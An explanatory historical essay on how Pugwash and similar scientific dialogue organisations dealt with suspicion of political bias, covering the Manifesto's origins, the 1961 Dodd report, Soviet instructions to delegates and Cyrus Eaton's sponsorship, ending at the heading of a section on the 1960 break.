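# How scientific dialogue organisations keep their credibility when suspected of taking political sides

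## What are scientific dialogue organisations, and whose trust do they need?

A scientific dialogue organisation regularly brings together scientists from rival countries to discuss security questions outside official negotiations. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash). It began in 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and it continues today. Later organisations have taken up other dangers. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), for instance, senior scientists discuss how to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

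Such an organisation has no power over any government and depends on its credibility, meaning an audience's willingness to see its participants and conclusions as competent and not secretly serving a side. The usual threat to credibility is perceived alignment, which is an audience's belief that the organisation favours a government, party or bloc, whether or not it does.

### The tracks of diplomacy

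Negotiation between governments is called track I. Track II diplomacy is unofficial talks between members of rival countries who speak for themselves rather than for their governments. The practice is older than the term, which Joseph Montville, then an American foreign service officer, coined in 1980 at a meeting on Soviet-American relations at the Esalen Institute in California. The Carter administration had recently halted cultural and educational exchanges in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Montville recalls in *Track II Diplomacy* that the organisers asked people why they had come, and he replied that his own work might count as track one and theirs as track two. In his fuller definition, track II may aim to influence public opinion as well as leaders, and it "is in no way a substitute" for official relations.

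In track 1.5 talks, some government officials also take part, in a personal capacity. Experts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) say the advantage is that officials can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas, though discussion may be more open still when no officials are in the room. Track 1.5 and track II are hard to distinguish in practice. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones (2015) describes participants who range from people with no tie to official life, through people very close to their governments, to officials "acting in their private capacity", and he doubts that any definition can cover every case. How freely participants can speak for themselves also depends partly on the state they return to. Montville remarks that nobody could ever have considered the North Koreans in such talks unofficial.

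Science diplomacy is a wider and looser term. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the historians Kraft and Sachse (2020) apply it to the miscellaneous efforts of scientists, alone or through institutions, to contribute to policy, often in contact with state officials. Scientific dialogues are both science diplomacy and track II, but the two don't always overlap. A physicist who advises her own government's delegation at arms talks is practising only science diplomacy, while retired diplomats who meet to discuss a border dispute are practising only track II.

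A front organisation can look much the same from outside. It presents itself as independent, but a government or party controls its policy. *Soviet International Fronts* (1983), a memorandum from the CIA's director to the president, describes ten major fronts whose targets included youth, trade unions, journalists and science workers. By the director's account, a department of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee directed them with help from the KGB, often through a control officer in a front's secretariat. The CIA was describing an adversary, but its charge was clearly that outsiders controlled the fronts' policy. An organisation is not a front merely because it has communist members or holds opinions that Moscow shares.

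### Pugwash in outline

In the early 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union moved from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs, which were hundreds of times more destructive. In March 1954 an American test, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than expected, and radioactive fallout landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) dates the worldwide alarm about fallout to this accident. Contact between Soviet and Western scientists had only just become possible. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001) remembered that they had hardly any relations under Stalin, and preparations for a joint conference began soon after Stalin died in March 1953.

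In December 1954 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk on the hydrogen bomb to an estimated seven million listeners. In *Taking a Stand*, Nickerson (2013) traces what followed through the letters in Russell's archive. The German physicist Max Born suggested a joint statement by Nobel laureates, while the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, pressed for a conference. The result was the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Nine of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April, days after signing. The signatories warned that the new weapons endangered the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference".

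The organisers first planned to meet in Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 left them without a venue or money. They turned to the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who agreed to pay if they met in his birthplace, the fishing village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957. Pugwash's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, counts seven Americans, three Soviet scientists, three Japanese, two British and two Canadians. Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland had one participant each. The sessions were closed to the press, and the participants issued a signed statement at the end.

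They aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists, and educate the public. The aim of influencing governments shaped how Pugwash worked. The Continuing Committee, the small group of scientists who ran it, invited people as individuals and held discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants were supposed to pass findings quietly to national governments through their political contacts.

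Russell argued that scientists were suited to this kind of dialogue because people with their training could be intellectually neutral even where their feelings were not. Rotblat thought that scientists who had read one another's papers already trusted one another's integrity. Kraft and Sachse treat the idea that scientists could put aside national allegiance as a myth, but one the project needed because it brought scientists to the table, helped keep them there in bad times, and matched what politicians and the public already believed about science. In the meetings, participants never stopped posturing along national and bloc lines. Russell himself sometimes drew the scientist's role narrowly, writing to the American geneticist Hermann Muller that how to avoid war was a political matter in which scientists had no special competence. An official who accepted a physicist's word on fallout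 therefore had no obvious reason to accept it on disarmament, and instead had to judge whose side the physicist was on.

### Four audiences

Scientific dialogue organisations need the trust of their participants' own governments, which issue passports, fund research and employ the officials the organisations hope to reach. They also need the trust of rival governments, which decide whether their scientists may attend and whether to pay attention to what those scientists report back. Fellow scientists decide whether to accept invitations and lend their reputations to the work. The press and the public matter too, because they influence politicians through public opinion, and Russell hoped that scientists "who represent nobody" might reach a larger public than an official body could.

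A step that reassures one of these audiences can alarm another. The Manifesto needed names from both sides to count for anything in the East, and Russell told Joliot-Curie that he, an anti-communist, wanted to work with him precisely because Joliot-Curie was a communist. Those names cost Russell others in the West. The German chemist Otto Hahn, who was planning a very similar appeal with Born, declined because of the communists and Easterners who would appear beside him. The American chemist Harold Urey wrote that he did not mind communists from communist countries but disliked those from democracies, and brought up Benedict Arnold, the general who changed sides in the American Revolution. (Urey also told the *New York Times* that the statement was futile and contained nothing new, so the company may not have been his only objection.)

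### How suspicion does harm

Suspicion of political bias can keep scientists away from a meeting. The organisers of the 1957 conference sent out 64 invitations; 30 scientists accepted and 22 attended. Rotblat later attributed many of the refusals to previous engagements, some to a fear that the conference had ulterior motives or a political bias, and only a few to open opposition. Nickerson quotes no count for each reason, and some of the previous engagements may have been polite excuses, so it is unknown how many scientists stayed away out of suspicion. According to Rotblat, the wariness lasted several years, until after the 1960 Moscow conference.

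Scientists had practical grounds for caution. Muller warned Russell in August 1955 that Americans would be suspicious of anyone who met with delegates from communist countries. Three years earlier the American authorities had twice refused a passport to Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist who later signed the Manifesto, and the Federation of American Scientists had reported direct appeals on his behalf to the president and the secretary of state. In April 1954, as the biochemist John Edsall recalled in The Scientist's *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab*, word spread at a meeting of American biologists that the Public Health Service had rejected or revoked grants for unclassified research. The decisions were based on security files that the researchers could neither see nor answer. Both cases predate Pugwash, but they suggest what an American scientist might have thought he was risking. The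 dialogue itself could also lose funding. Kraft and Sachse report that American funders wary of the association gave to less contentious causes.

Government officials have also been wary of these dialogues. One British view was that the conferences were at first little better than "Communist front gatherings", according to an article from the History News Network, and the Foreign Office initially thought that the nuclear physicist John Cockcroft should not attend the Moscow conference. Official dislike of private diplomacy long predates the Cold War. Under the Logan Act, which the US Congress passed in 1799, a citizen can face up to three years in prison for unauthorised dealings with a foreign government meant to influence a dispute with the United States. George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, admitted long afterwards that he had been "somewhat leery" of track II while in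 office. He feared that it would interfere with official efforts and confuse others about the US position, which can happen even when a dialogue is neutral.

If officials stay away, a dialogue's findings lose their best route to people who could use them. USIP's experts judge that unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process, for example through confidential briefings or influential participants. That connection was weak in talks between Americans and Iranians. According to *Track II Diplomacy*, in USIP's Iran Primer, the talks expanded between 1997 and 2005 but had limited effect on policy because volatile relations between Washington and Tehran impeded the transfer of results. Tehran stepped back from the talks after President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's election in 2005. The cause was hostility between the two states more than distrust of any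 organiser, but an organiser that officials distrust has the same difficulty getting results to them.

Suspicion can also reinforce itself, because when cautious people stay away, those who remain look more partisan, which gives the next cautious person a better reason to refuse. Alexander Haddow, of the Chester Beatty Research Institute in London, told Russell that he would feel out of place on the Manifesto unless its British signatories were more representative of the country's science. The British scientists who signed included Cecil Powell, a communist, and Rotblat, whose disclosures about hydrogen bomb tests had caused a furore in the House of Lords.

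### Closeness to power

The natural remedy is to invite people whom governments already trust. Muller urged Russell to include on the Western side as many people as possible like the physicist Arthur Compton, men "regarded with favor by the leading political powers of their own countries". Muller did not think he fitted this description, and gave that as a major objection to taking an active role himself. Pugwash came to rely on the same reasoning. According to its own history, ideas from its meetings reach policy-makers quickly because many participants are government advisers, leading figures in academies of science, or past and future holders of high office.

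Scientists who can pass ideas to their government may also be taking instructions from it. Kraft and Sachse write that in the Soviet bloc and China the state chose participants for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Soviet members of the Continuing Committee had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and the Russian-American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who sat on the same committee, could criticise their governments openly but were not part of them, and often depended on better-connected colleagues for access. Matthew Evangelista, who studied Pugwash in the Soviet Union, has used the term "paradox of state strength" to describe how scientists under a centralised dictatorship could reach the centre of power more easily than scientists in a democracy. Soviet academicians' closeness to their government gave Western officials a reason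 both to value talks with them and to distrust what they said.

Closeness also makes joining riskier. Lord Adrian, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, was unofficially involved with the bodies investigating the risks of hydrogen bomb tests, and he declined to sign the Manifesto because he wanted to remain an impartial adviser. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha was collecting data on the effects of nuclear weapons and feared that a public commitment would prejudice the work. Both men had the standing that Russell's project needed, and both thought signing would reduce it.

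### Bias and the appearance of bias

An organisation is biased when its agenda, choice of participants or conclusions favour one side. To establish this, historians need minutes, accounts and instructions. Evidence that people thought an organisation was biased is found in refusals, official memoranda and newspaper columns. People can be wrong in either direction about whether an organisation is impartial.

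The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn, for example, hesitated to sign the Manifesto because the Eastern side had misused "peace" resolutions for propaganda. He distrusted Russell's document because it resembled those resolutions, though he did not accuse Russell of working for Moscow. An organiser today can provoke the same distrust with a line on its website. The NCAFP, an American foreign policy committee that runs such talks, describes them on its page *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* as a way of resolving conflicts and "promoting America's strategic interest". That phrase may reassure an American donor, but a participant from a rival country could take it to mean that the talks serve America, however fairly the committee conducts them.

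At the first plenary session in Pugwash, Rabinowitch noticed that the Soviet interpreter was adding a propagandistic slant to a colleague's statements. This was closer to actual bias, but the slant came from one delegation, not from an organisation under Moscow's control.

Russell insisted that people must see the conference as neutral, so he kept it apart from the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a communist-led body that opposed American but not Soviet nuclear weapons. Yet, as Kraft and colleagues point out, three of his fellow organisers, Joliot-Curie, Powell and the physicist Eric Burhop, were senior figures in that federation. The refusals in Russell's archive show how such ties looked to other scientists, but not whether the federation, or Moscow behind it, had any control over what Pugwash did.

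## Was Pugwash a communist front, as its critics said?

In May 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist subversion, published *Pugwash conferences*, a 139-page staff analysis of the meetings. It is also known as the Dodd report, after Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut senator on the subcommittee who denounced the meetings as "communist conclaves".

The Federation of American Scientists printed the report's fifteen conclusions in its newsletter. The staff wrote that the founders of the conferences included supporters of communist causes, one of them a leading French communist (evidently Joliot-Curie), and that Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the conferences, sympathised with Soviet policies. They also wrote that the Soviet Academy of Sciences, itself under party discipline, had picked experienced political operators as delegates, while the Americans came as individuals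 and mostly did not understand whom they were dealing with. They accused the Soviet delegates of pressing for unanimous conclusions, discrediting American nuclear policy and using the meetings to put pressure on Washington.

The evidence for these larger claims was thin. Dodd's sources were merely favourable articles in leftist publications such as the *Daily Worker*, according to the historian Paul Rubinson's chapter on American Pugwash in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). One of the fifteen conclusions is that the communist press had been uniformly sympathetic, but communist newspapers would have praised Pugwash whether Moscow ran it or merely liked its members' views on nuclear tests. The staff also conceded that their point about enforced unanimity might not apply to the latest conference, held in Moscow.

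The staff never quite called Pugwash a front, if a front is a body whose policy a government or party controls. They wrote that Soviet delegates "sought" to lead and that the conferences served Soviet purposes, but not that the Soviet government decided what Pugwash did. The suspicion lasted, and as late as 1980 the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives received material on Soviet use of the conferences.

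### What the charge cost American participants

Rubinson judges that the Dodd report had little immediate effect. John F. Kennedy had taken office four months earlier and had chosen Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had attended the Moscow conference, as his science adviser. But in 1963 conservative senators revived Dodd's attacks during hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They said Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow and had been planning nuclear tests all along.

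Many scientists were wary of Pugwash before the report came out. In the late 1950s Rabinowitch surveyed American colleagues, and 13 of the 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences who replied opposed the meetings. They distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. Rotblat found that 48 per cent of British scientists were in favour of Pugwash, 27 per cent were against and 25 per cent were indifferent. About one in six told him they had ignored an earlier questionnaire because they did not want to get involved in anything political. Only 2 per cent gave the views of Pugwash's committee members as their reason.

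Visas were another difficulty. Rubinson describes the case of Michel Magat, a French scientist who told Rabinowitch in July 1958 that American officials had delayed his visa until it was too late to attend a radiation conference in Vermont. Magat suspected that the delay was connected to his "pacifist activities", over which the United States had refused him a visa in 1952. Pugwash had not caused his trouble, but he asked whether it was right for Pugwash to meet in a country that might shut out people like him. Pugwash met in the United States in 1961 and then not again until 1970.

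Linus Pauling, who went to four Pugwash conferences between 1958 and 1962, faced the most public attacks. In March 1961, Senate investigators accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that communists had exploited his petition to the United Nations against nuclear testing (The Press, *Pro-Soviet Bias*, 1961). Pauling sued *National Review* and other publications that had called him a communist sympathiser. His lawsuits went well at first, but in 1964 a Supreme Court ruling made it harder for public figures to prove libel. His petition and wider activism had made him a target, and he might have been one even without Pugwash.

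The criticism most clearly harmed the American group as a whole in its dealings with Lyndon Johnson's administration. Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, and Johnson sent one to a meeting in India in January 1964. That September, Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty cabled from the next conference, in Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, asking for another. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a repeated official blessing. A State Department official had warned Bundy more frankly, in a handwritten note, that a greeting might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

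Rubinson found no comments on Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964, and so thinks Johnson had little to fear. But Johnson had some reason to worry. The staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee were preparing a second analysis of Pugwash. *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the movement as of October that year. Johnson had also served with Dodd in the Senate, and once said that if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism, it would finish him politically.

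The State Department also cooled towards Pugwash. In December 1964 Llewellyn Thompson, its ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, wrote to Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who led the American group, that the Karlovy Vary conference had been "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". The department considered cutting off funds. It briefed American participants discreetly but sent no official representative, so that it could more easily disown an unsatisfactory meeting.

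Pugwash lost access for several reasons besides anti-communism. Johnson did not want scientists shaping national security policy, and he also spurned his own scientific advisers on nuclear weapons. Many scientists, including some in Pugwash, were trying to stop his war in Vietnam. Feld recalled in 1981 that Pugwash seemed less interesting once the superpowers were negotiating regularly, because there were so many other channels. These causes overlapped, so the loss of access does not show how much damage Dodd did.

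The Americans who ran the group did not treat the charge as urgent. In 1966 the president of Cornell University reported that Italian friends had seen a poster for a Pugwash meeting and concluded that communists had taken it over. Feld did no more than go through the names. One Italian was "certainly not a communist", another had long made trouble for the communists, and a Polish intellectual was "certainly a Communist", as one might expect of a Pole invited to an East-West meeting. A year later Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, warned Feld and his colleagues that Pugwash would lose its value to everybody if it became known only as a communist front. By then Feld was more worried about the opposite suspicion, that the CIA was using Pugwash.

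### The communists at the beginning

The staff were largely right about the founders. Geoffrey Roberts, in another chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, traces the idea of a conference to the World Federation of Scientific Workers. A left-leaning British scientists' union set up the Federation in 1946, and delegates from fourteen countries elected Joliot-Curie its president. He had joined the French Communist Party during the Resistance. In 1950 the French government dismissed him as head of its atomic energy commission after he declared that communist scientists would never help make war on the Soviet Union.

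The Federation had wanted a conference for years. In 1951 Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist who later signed the Manifesto, proposed at its assembly that a politically diverse committee independent of the Federation organise one. In 1953 the assembly instructed its executive to hold a broad conference on weapons of mass destruction. In January 1955 Eric Burhop wrote on the Federation's behalf to a hundred scientists around the world, proposing a public statement and a meeting to draw it up.

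Russell wanted to issue the statement without holding the meeting. He told Einstein that a conference would take a long time to organise, run into visa difficulties, and produce disagreements that would spoil any clear impression on the public. Burhop then visited Russell, at Joliot-Curie's suggestion, to discuss the text. The draft of 5 April 1955 opened with the call for scientists to assemble. Joliot-Curie obtained further amendments before he signed. Roberts argues that Pugwash might not have happened without Joliot-Curie and the Federation.

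Moscow contributed little at this stage. Joliot-Curie worried that Russell had introduced pacifist ideas into the text, and he asked Ilya Ehrenburg, a Soviet writer and emissary to the peace movement, whether to break off the talks. Ehrenburg asked the party for instructions. The party replied with questions, including what Joliot-Curie thought Russell was trying to achieve. Meanwhile, Russell had sent the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn a draft and an invitation to sign. With the party leadership's approval, Skobeltsyn replied that Russell could have all the necessary signatures if he changed the text and called the signatories together to agree on it. Neither happened, and no Soviet scientist signed.

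The Manifesto even repeated a claim that Moscow had recently tried to suppress. In January 1955 Joliot-Curie said in a speech that a nuclear war could destroy all human life. Critics in the Soviet leadership had just attacked that idea as too pessimistic about socialism's chances of survival, and Moscow urgently told its representatives to make him back down. He was ready to resign rather than do so, and by the summer he had got his way. The same warning became central to Russell's text.

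Communists helped to found Pugwash, and one of them was in touch with Moscow at the time. Their role in founding it does not establish who ran it afterwards. Joliot-Curie died in August 1958, a year after the first conference. Kraft and Sachse note that Burhop stepped back because he feared that his politics would harm Pugwash's reputation.

### How Moscow prepared its delegates

In his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, Fabian Lüscher uses the Soviet Pugwash group's records to show how the state selected and briefed its participants. For the first conference, the Presidium of the party's Central Committee, then the country's highest political body, approved a delegation of four. The chemist Aleksandr Topchiev led it. He was the Academy's chief scientific secretary, a former deputy minister and a party member since 1932. The others were Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin, and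 Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially a translator and aide to Topchiev.

The party sent the delegates its instructions through the Academy. Those for the second conference, at Lac Beauport, Quebec, in 1958, ran to twelve pages and covered almost every eventuality. The main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight for the ban of atomic and hydrogen weapons". Delegates were to bring up the Sputnik satellites, which had shown that Soviet rockets could reach any point on earth, and to say that mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They were also to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone and describe the peaceful uses of atomic energy as harmless. For the conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, later that year, the party wanted participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. In 1959 it told the delegates to demand an immediate and permanent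 end to all nuclear tests and to rebut Western objections about verification.

The party also used Pugwash at home, which it could do without the agreement of anyone outside the Soviet Union. Within weeks of the first conference the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that scientists' opinions carried great weight with the public. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee ordered a press campaign and a large scientific meeting in Moscow. By 13 August organisers had collected 198 signatures for a statement that praised Pugwash and supported the Soviet proposal for a halt to nuclear tests without inspections. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered to endorse the government's position.

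The Soviet delegation reported back after each trip, and its accounts could differ sharply from the public ones. The official statement from the Moscow conference of 1960 described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the Soviet report described arguments and American accusations from the start and named Doty as someone who repeatedly provoked disputes. These reports are difficult to use as evidence because the delegates had to persuade the party that further meetings were worthwhile, which gave them a reason to exaggerate both their obedience and their victories. Lüscher borrows the phrase "speaking bolshevik" for this habit of putting everything in the party's language.

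Soviet scientists had little room to disagree with their government in public, but they had some room to act in private. When Russell asked Topchiev in October 1956 about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier, Topchiev said he could not give a correct account because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. At Lac Beauport, the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested unofficial talks on disarmament between small groups of Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet atomic programme privately took the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The Central Committee's Presidium approved it in June 1958, and the talks took place in 1960.

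In the autumn of 1959 Topchiev had to deal with a paper Szilard had sent Khrushchev, which proposed that the two powers accept nuclear weapons and agree a price list of cities that each could destroy in retaliation. Topchiev stayed within the party line while protecting his contact. He passed the paper on, called the price list "cynical", and advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet Union. He explained that publication would have required a sharp editorial reply, which would hardly help relations with a member of the Pugwash movement.

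Lüscher writes that Pavlichenko was monitoring the first meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service, and later calls him an informant. Lüscher cites two earlier historians, Bernd Kubbig and Lawrence Wittner, but no KGB file. Pavlichenko therefore probably did work for the KGB, but Lüscher's evidence does not show whether he was a career intelligence officer or only an informant. He was also probably the interpreter whose propagandistic slant Rabinowitch noticed at the first plenary session. He could report on what foreigners said and keep watch on his own colleagues, but neither would have given him a say in how Pugwash ran its affairs.

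Rotblat later conceded that a few Soviet participants had been sent to push the party line. The directives suggest that he understated the party's role, because it instructed whole delegations, including members who were genuine and distinguished scientists.

### What control looked like elsewhere

Pugwash, as Lüscher and Rubinson describe it, differed clearly from Joliot-Curie's other organisations. The World Federation of Scientific Workers called itself a home for scientists of all opinions, though Joliot-Curie and some of its other leading figures were communists. William Styles, in a 2018 article on the British intelligence services' surveillance of the federation, classes it as a Soviet front. Roberts describes in more detail how the World Peace Council was controlled. Joliot-Curie also headed this communist-led body, which collected hundreds of millions of signatures on petitions.

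| | World Peace Council | Pugwash |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Moscow provided substantial funds through the Soviet Peace Committee. | Eaton paid at first, then mainly Western foundations and individuals. The Soviet Academy gave the London office a modest sum, much of it in roubles that the office could not use. |
| Staff | The Soviet Peace Committee supplied people for the headquarters. | Rotblat ran the central office from London. |
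| Instructions | The party instructed its two main emissaries before every meeting of the Council's leaders. | The party instructed the Soviet delegates to each conference. |
| Participants | Soviet diplomats helped to recruit for the world congresses. | Moscow chose the Soviet delegates, and the Continuing Committee and national groups found the others. |
| Political line | The movement generally followed Soviet diplomacy. It broke with the Yugoslav peace committee after Stalin fell out with Tito. | Members argued over the Soviet line at the conferences, and Western participants criticised it openly. |

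The Soviet instructions to delegates at the Council and at Pugwash look alike, so a list of them cannot prove that Pugwash was a front. But the delegates carried them out in different settings. In the Council, they spoke for the government that funded it and helped to staff its office, while at Pugwash they faced people who were independent of Moscow, some of whom advised the American president.

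The quarrels at Pugwash do not by themselves prove its independence, because even the Council, which depended heavily on Moscow, could refuse a Soviet request. In 1956 Soviet representatives failed to get it to endorse the invasion of Hungary. Roberts also rejects the idea that the Council simply transmitted Soviet orders. After consulting leaders such as Joliot-Curie, its Soviet emissaries often wrote the recommendations that later came back to them as directives. The money, the staff and the make-up of the leadership are stronger evidence than the quarrels.

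### Attempted influence, actual influence and control

It is beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet party tried to influence Pugwash. How far it succeeded is harder to judge, because Pugwash and Moscow agreed on some things for their own reasons, such as the need to stop nuclear tests. A scientist who had worried about fallout since the Castle Bravo accident could oppose testing without any Soviet persuasion, but to Dodd his position would have looked the same as one that Moscow had influenced.

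The issues on which Moscow and the West disagreed are therefore better evidence of whether Pugwash followed the Soviet line. In 1957 the Soviet government wanted nuclear tests halted without inspections, but from the second conference on, much of the discussion of a test ban at Pugwash was about inspection and verification. The official Soviet aim was complete disarmament, but Szilard repeatedly argued at the conferences for a stable balance of terror. The Soviet instructions for Kitzbühel called for a condemnation of American and British action in the Middle East, but the resulting declaration, as Lüscher summarises it, was about the dangers of nuclear weapons and the resources they consumed. Topchiev told the Academy that the Soviet point of view had prevailed in the declaration, but it had grown out of a draft by Rabinowitch, who had good reason to dislike the Soviet system and criticised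 it openly.

The best evidence of Soviet influence concerns the wording of later public statements. Alvin Weinberg, a prominent American physicist, reminded Feld in 1965 that at one conference the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". In 1967 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, complained of a one-sided statement from the Continuing Committee. He understood that the American participants regarded it as "bacon" for the Soviet scientists to take home. If he was right, the Americans knowingly gave way on some phrases to help their colleagues justify the trip. Feld admitted something close to this when he told Thompson that the discussions were worth conceding an occasional small propaganda advantage.

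Not every statement that annoyed Washington was a Soviet success, however. Thompson had been angered partly because a working group at Karlovy Vary unanimously opposed an American plan for a NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. The American geneticist Bentley Glass denied that the Russians had twisted American opinion, and thought the State Department was overestimating support for the plan at home. Frank Long of Cornell, another American participant, granted that the statement was hard on the American position but did not consider this serious.

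There is no comparable evidence that the Soviet Union controlled Pugwash. In May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch to protest and sent copies to Russell, Rotblat, Powell, Glass and the American geochemist Harrison Brown. All six recipients sat on the Continuing Committee. Topchiev urged them to speak out publicly against American policy, but he could not instruct them to do so. Rabinowitch replied that he regretted the setback to relations between the two countries, and called the aircraft "an American observation plane". In 1968, after Soviet troops had entered Czechoslovakia, Doty wrote in a Pugwash report that the United States should end the Vietnam War and the Soviet Union should get out of Czechoslovakia.

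Lüscher points out that little evidence exists of what delegates said to one another informally in the early years, so private persuasion may have achieved more than the reports show, in either direction. But an organisation is a front only if someone outside it can decide its policy, and nobody has produced a document in which Moscow did that for Pugwash. Dodd's staff had good grounds to warn Americans that the Soviet scientists were under orders, but not to treat the American participants as if they were too.

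## Who pays for the dialogue, and how does the money affect its standing?

Dodd's staff devoted twelve pages of their report to Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for three of the first five Pugwash conferences, although he was neither a scientist nor a member of the Continuing Committee.

### Cyrus Eaton and the first conferences

Eaton had made his fortune in Cleveland in coal, iron, steel and railways. In December 1954 he announced that he would turn his house in Pugwash into a "Thinkers' Lodge", where intellectuals from different countries could discuss the problems of the day. The first guests came in August 1955. Eaton saw the 1957 scientists' conference as one meeting in a longer series. Zaidi (2023), in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, points out that it also borrowed from the earlier meetings. Eaton's guests had already been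 meeting behind closed doors and speaking for themselves rather than their institutions.

Eaton wrote to Russell on 13 July 1955, four days after Russell read out the Manifesto, and offered to pay for a conference if it met in Pugwash. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. According to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020), Russell and his colleagues rejected both conditions and hoped for a sponsor who would make none. When the plan to meet in Delhi failed, Russell wrote to Eaton again in November 1956. This time Russell and Rotblat accepted, but they insisted on keeping the conference strictly separate from Eaton's other activities.

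Eaton provided office staff as well as paying for travel and lodging. His personal assistant, Betty Royon, and her secretaries ran the conference office. At Lac Beauport in 1958 they processed nearly 1,000 pages, working nights so that participants could read a record of each day's discussion the next morning. Royon's office then compiled the official proceedings and posted them to participants and heads of government. It also sent a questionnaire about Pugwash's future to 35,000 scientists, which nobody else in the organisation had the staff to do.

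Historians differ on how many conferences Eaton financed. Sachse calls him the sole funder of the first two, while Zaidi writes that he paid in full for the first three and helped with two more. The Americans who broke with him in 1960 counted three, all in Canada, which were the first, second and fifth. Sachse also writes that Eaton and his wife Anne took care of everything at the fifth. Eaton therefore probably financed three conferences, but the third, in Austria, was not one of them.

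| Conference | Who paid | Who did the office work |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | Eaton | Eaton's staff |
| Lac Beauport, March 1958 | Eaton | Eaton's staff |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | Mainly Austrian public funds. Private donors, including Eaton, paid for American travel. | Eaton's staff, at his expense |
| Baden, summer 1959 | Others, without Eaton | The organisers, though Eaton's office prepared the proceedings |
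| Pugwash, August 1959 | Eaton | Eaton's staff |

Eaton got attention at the Austrian conference far out of proportion to his share of the money. The American participants had to raise their own travel costs, and about a dozen donors gave $24,000 between them. Eaton gave $10,000, or 42 per cent, and the others averaged less than $1,300 each. His share of the whole cost must have been smaller, since Austria was paying most of the other costs. He nevertheless insisted on giving one of the closing public speeches in Vienna, where the other speakers included Russell and the Austrian president. He had come straight from visiting Khrushchev in Moscow, and Americans took more notice of that visit than of the conference.

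### Eaton and Khrushchev

Eaton's friendship with Soviet officials began with the US government's encouragement. In 1955, at the State Department's request, he hosted a group of Soviet farm officials and a group of Soviet journalists that included Khrushchev's son-in-law. After the Lac Beauport conference he sent Khrushchev the proceedings, and Khrushchev replied warmly at the end of May 1958. Within days Eaton issued a public statement discussing the conference, although the Continuing Committee had decided not to publish any documents from it.

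Earlier that month Eaton had given a nationally televised interview to Mike Wallace. He began with the success of the scientists' conference, then said that communism was here to stay and that American agencies spied on people more extensively than Hitler's had. The chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced a subpoena, but Eaton never received it, and most North American newspapers defended his right to speak. But some of the criticism fell on Pugwash. In a series of broadcasts that summer, the conservative commentator Fulton Lewis Jr accused Eaton of financing a conference from which scientists issued Soviet propaganda.

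Eaton was not a communist. He told Wallace that the more the Russians saw of American life, the more they would want American homes, food and cars. Zaidi defends him as a sincere internationalist against historians who have dismissed him as naive, but his sincerity did little for Pugwash's reputation. In Sachse's reading, Khrushchev hoped that an American capitalist's sponsorship would dispel the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front. In the United States, Eaton's sponsorship strengthened that suspicion.

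In early May 1960 the Soviet news agency reported that Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize. On 19 May, just after the nuclear powers' Paris summit collapsed over the U-2 affair, Khrushchev held his plane at Orly airport and chatted with the Eatons for twenty minutes in front of press cameras. In July, Skobeltsyn travelled from Moscow to Pugwash to speak to about 5,000 people at the prize ceremony. Because he sat on the Continuing Committee, his presence made the two kinds of Pugwash conference still harder to tell apart. In his acceptance speech Eaton counted the five scientists' meetings among "more than 20 conferences" under the Pugwash name.

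### The break of 1960

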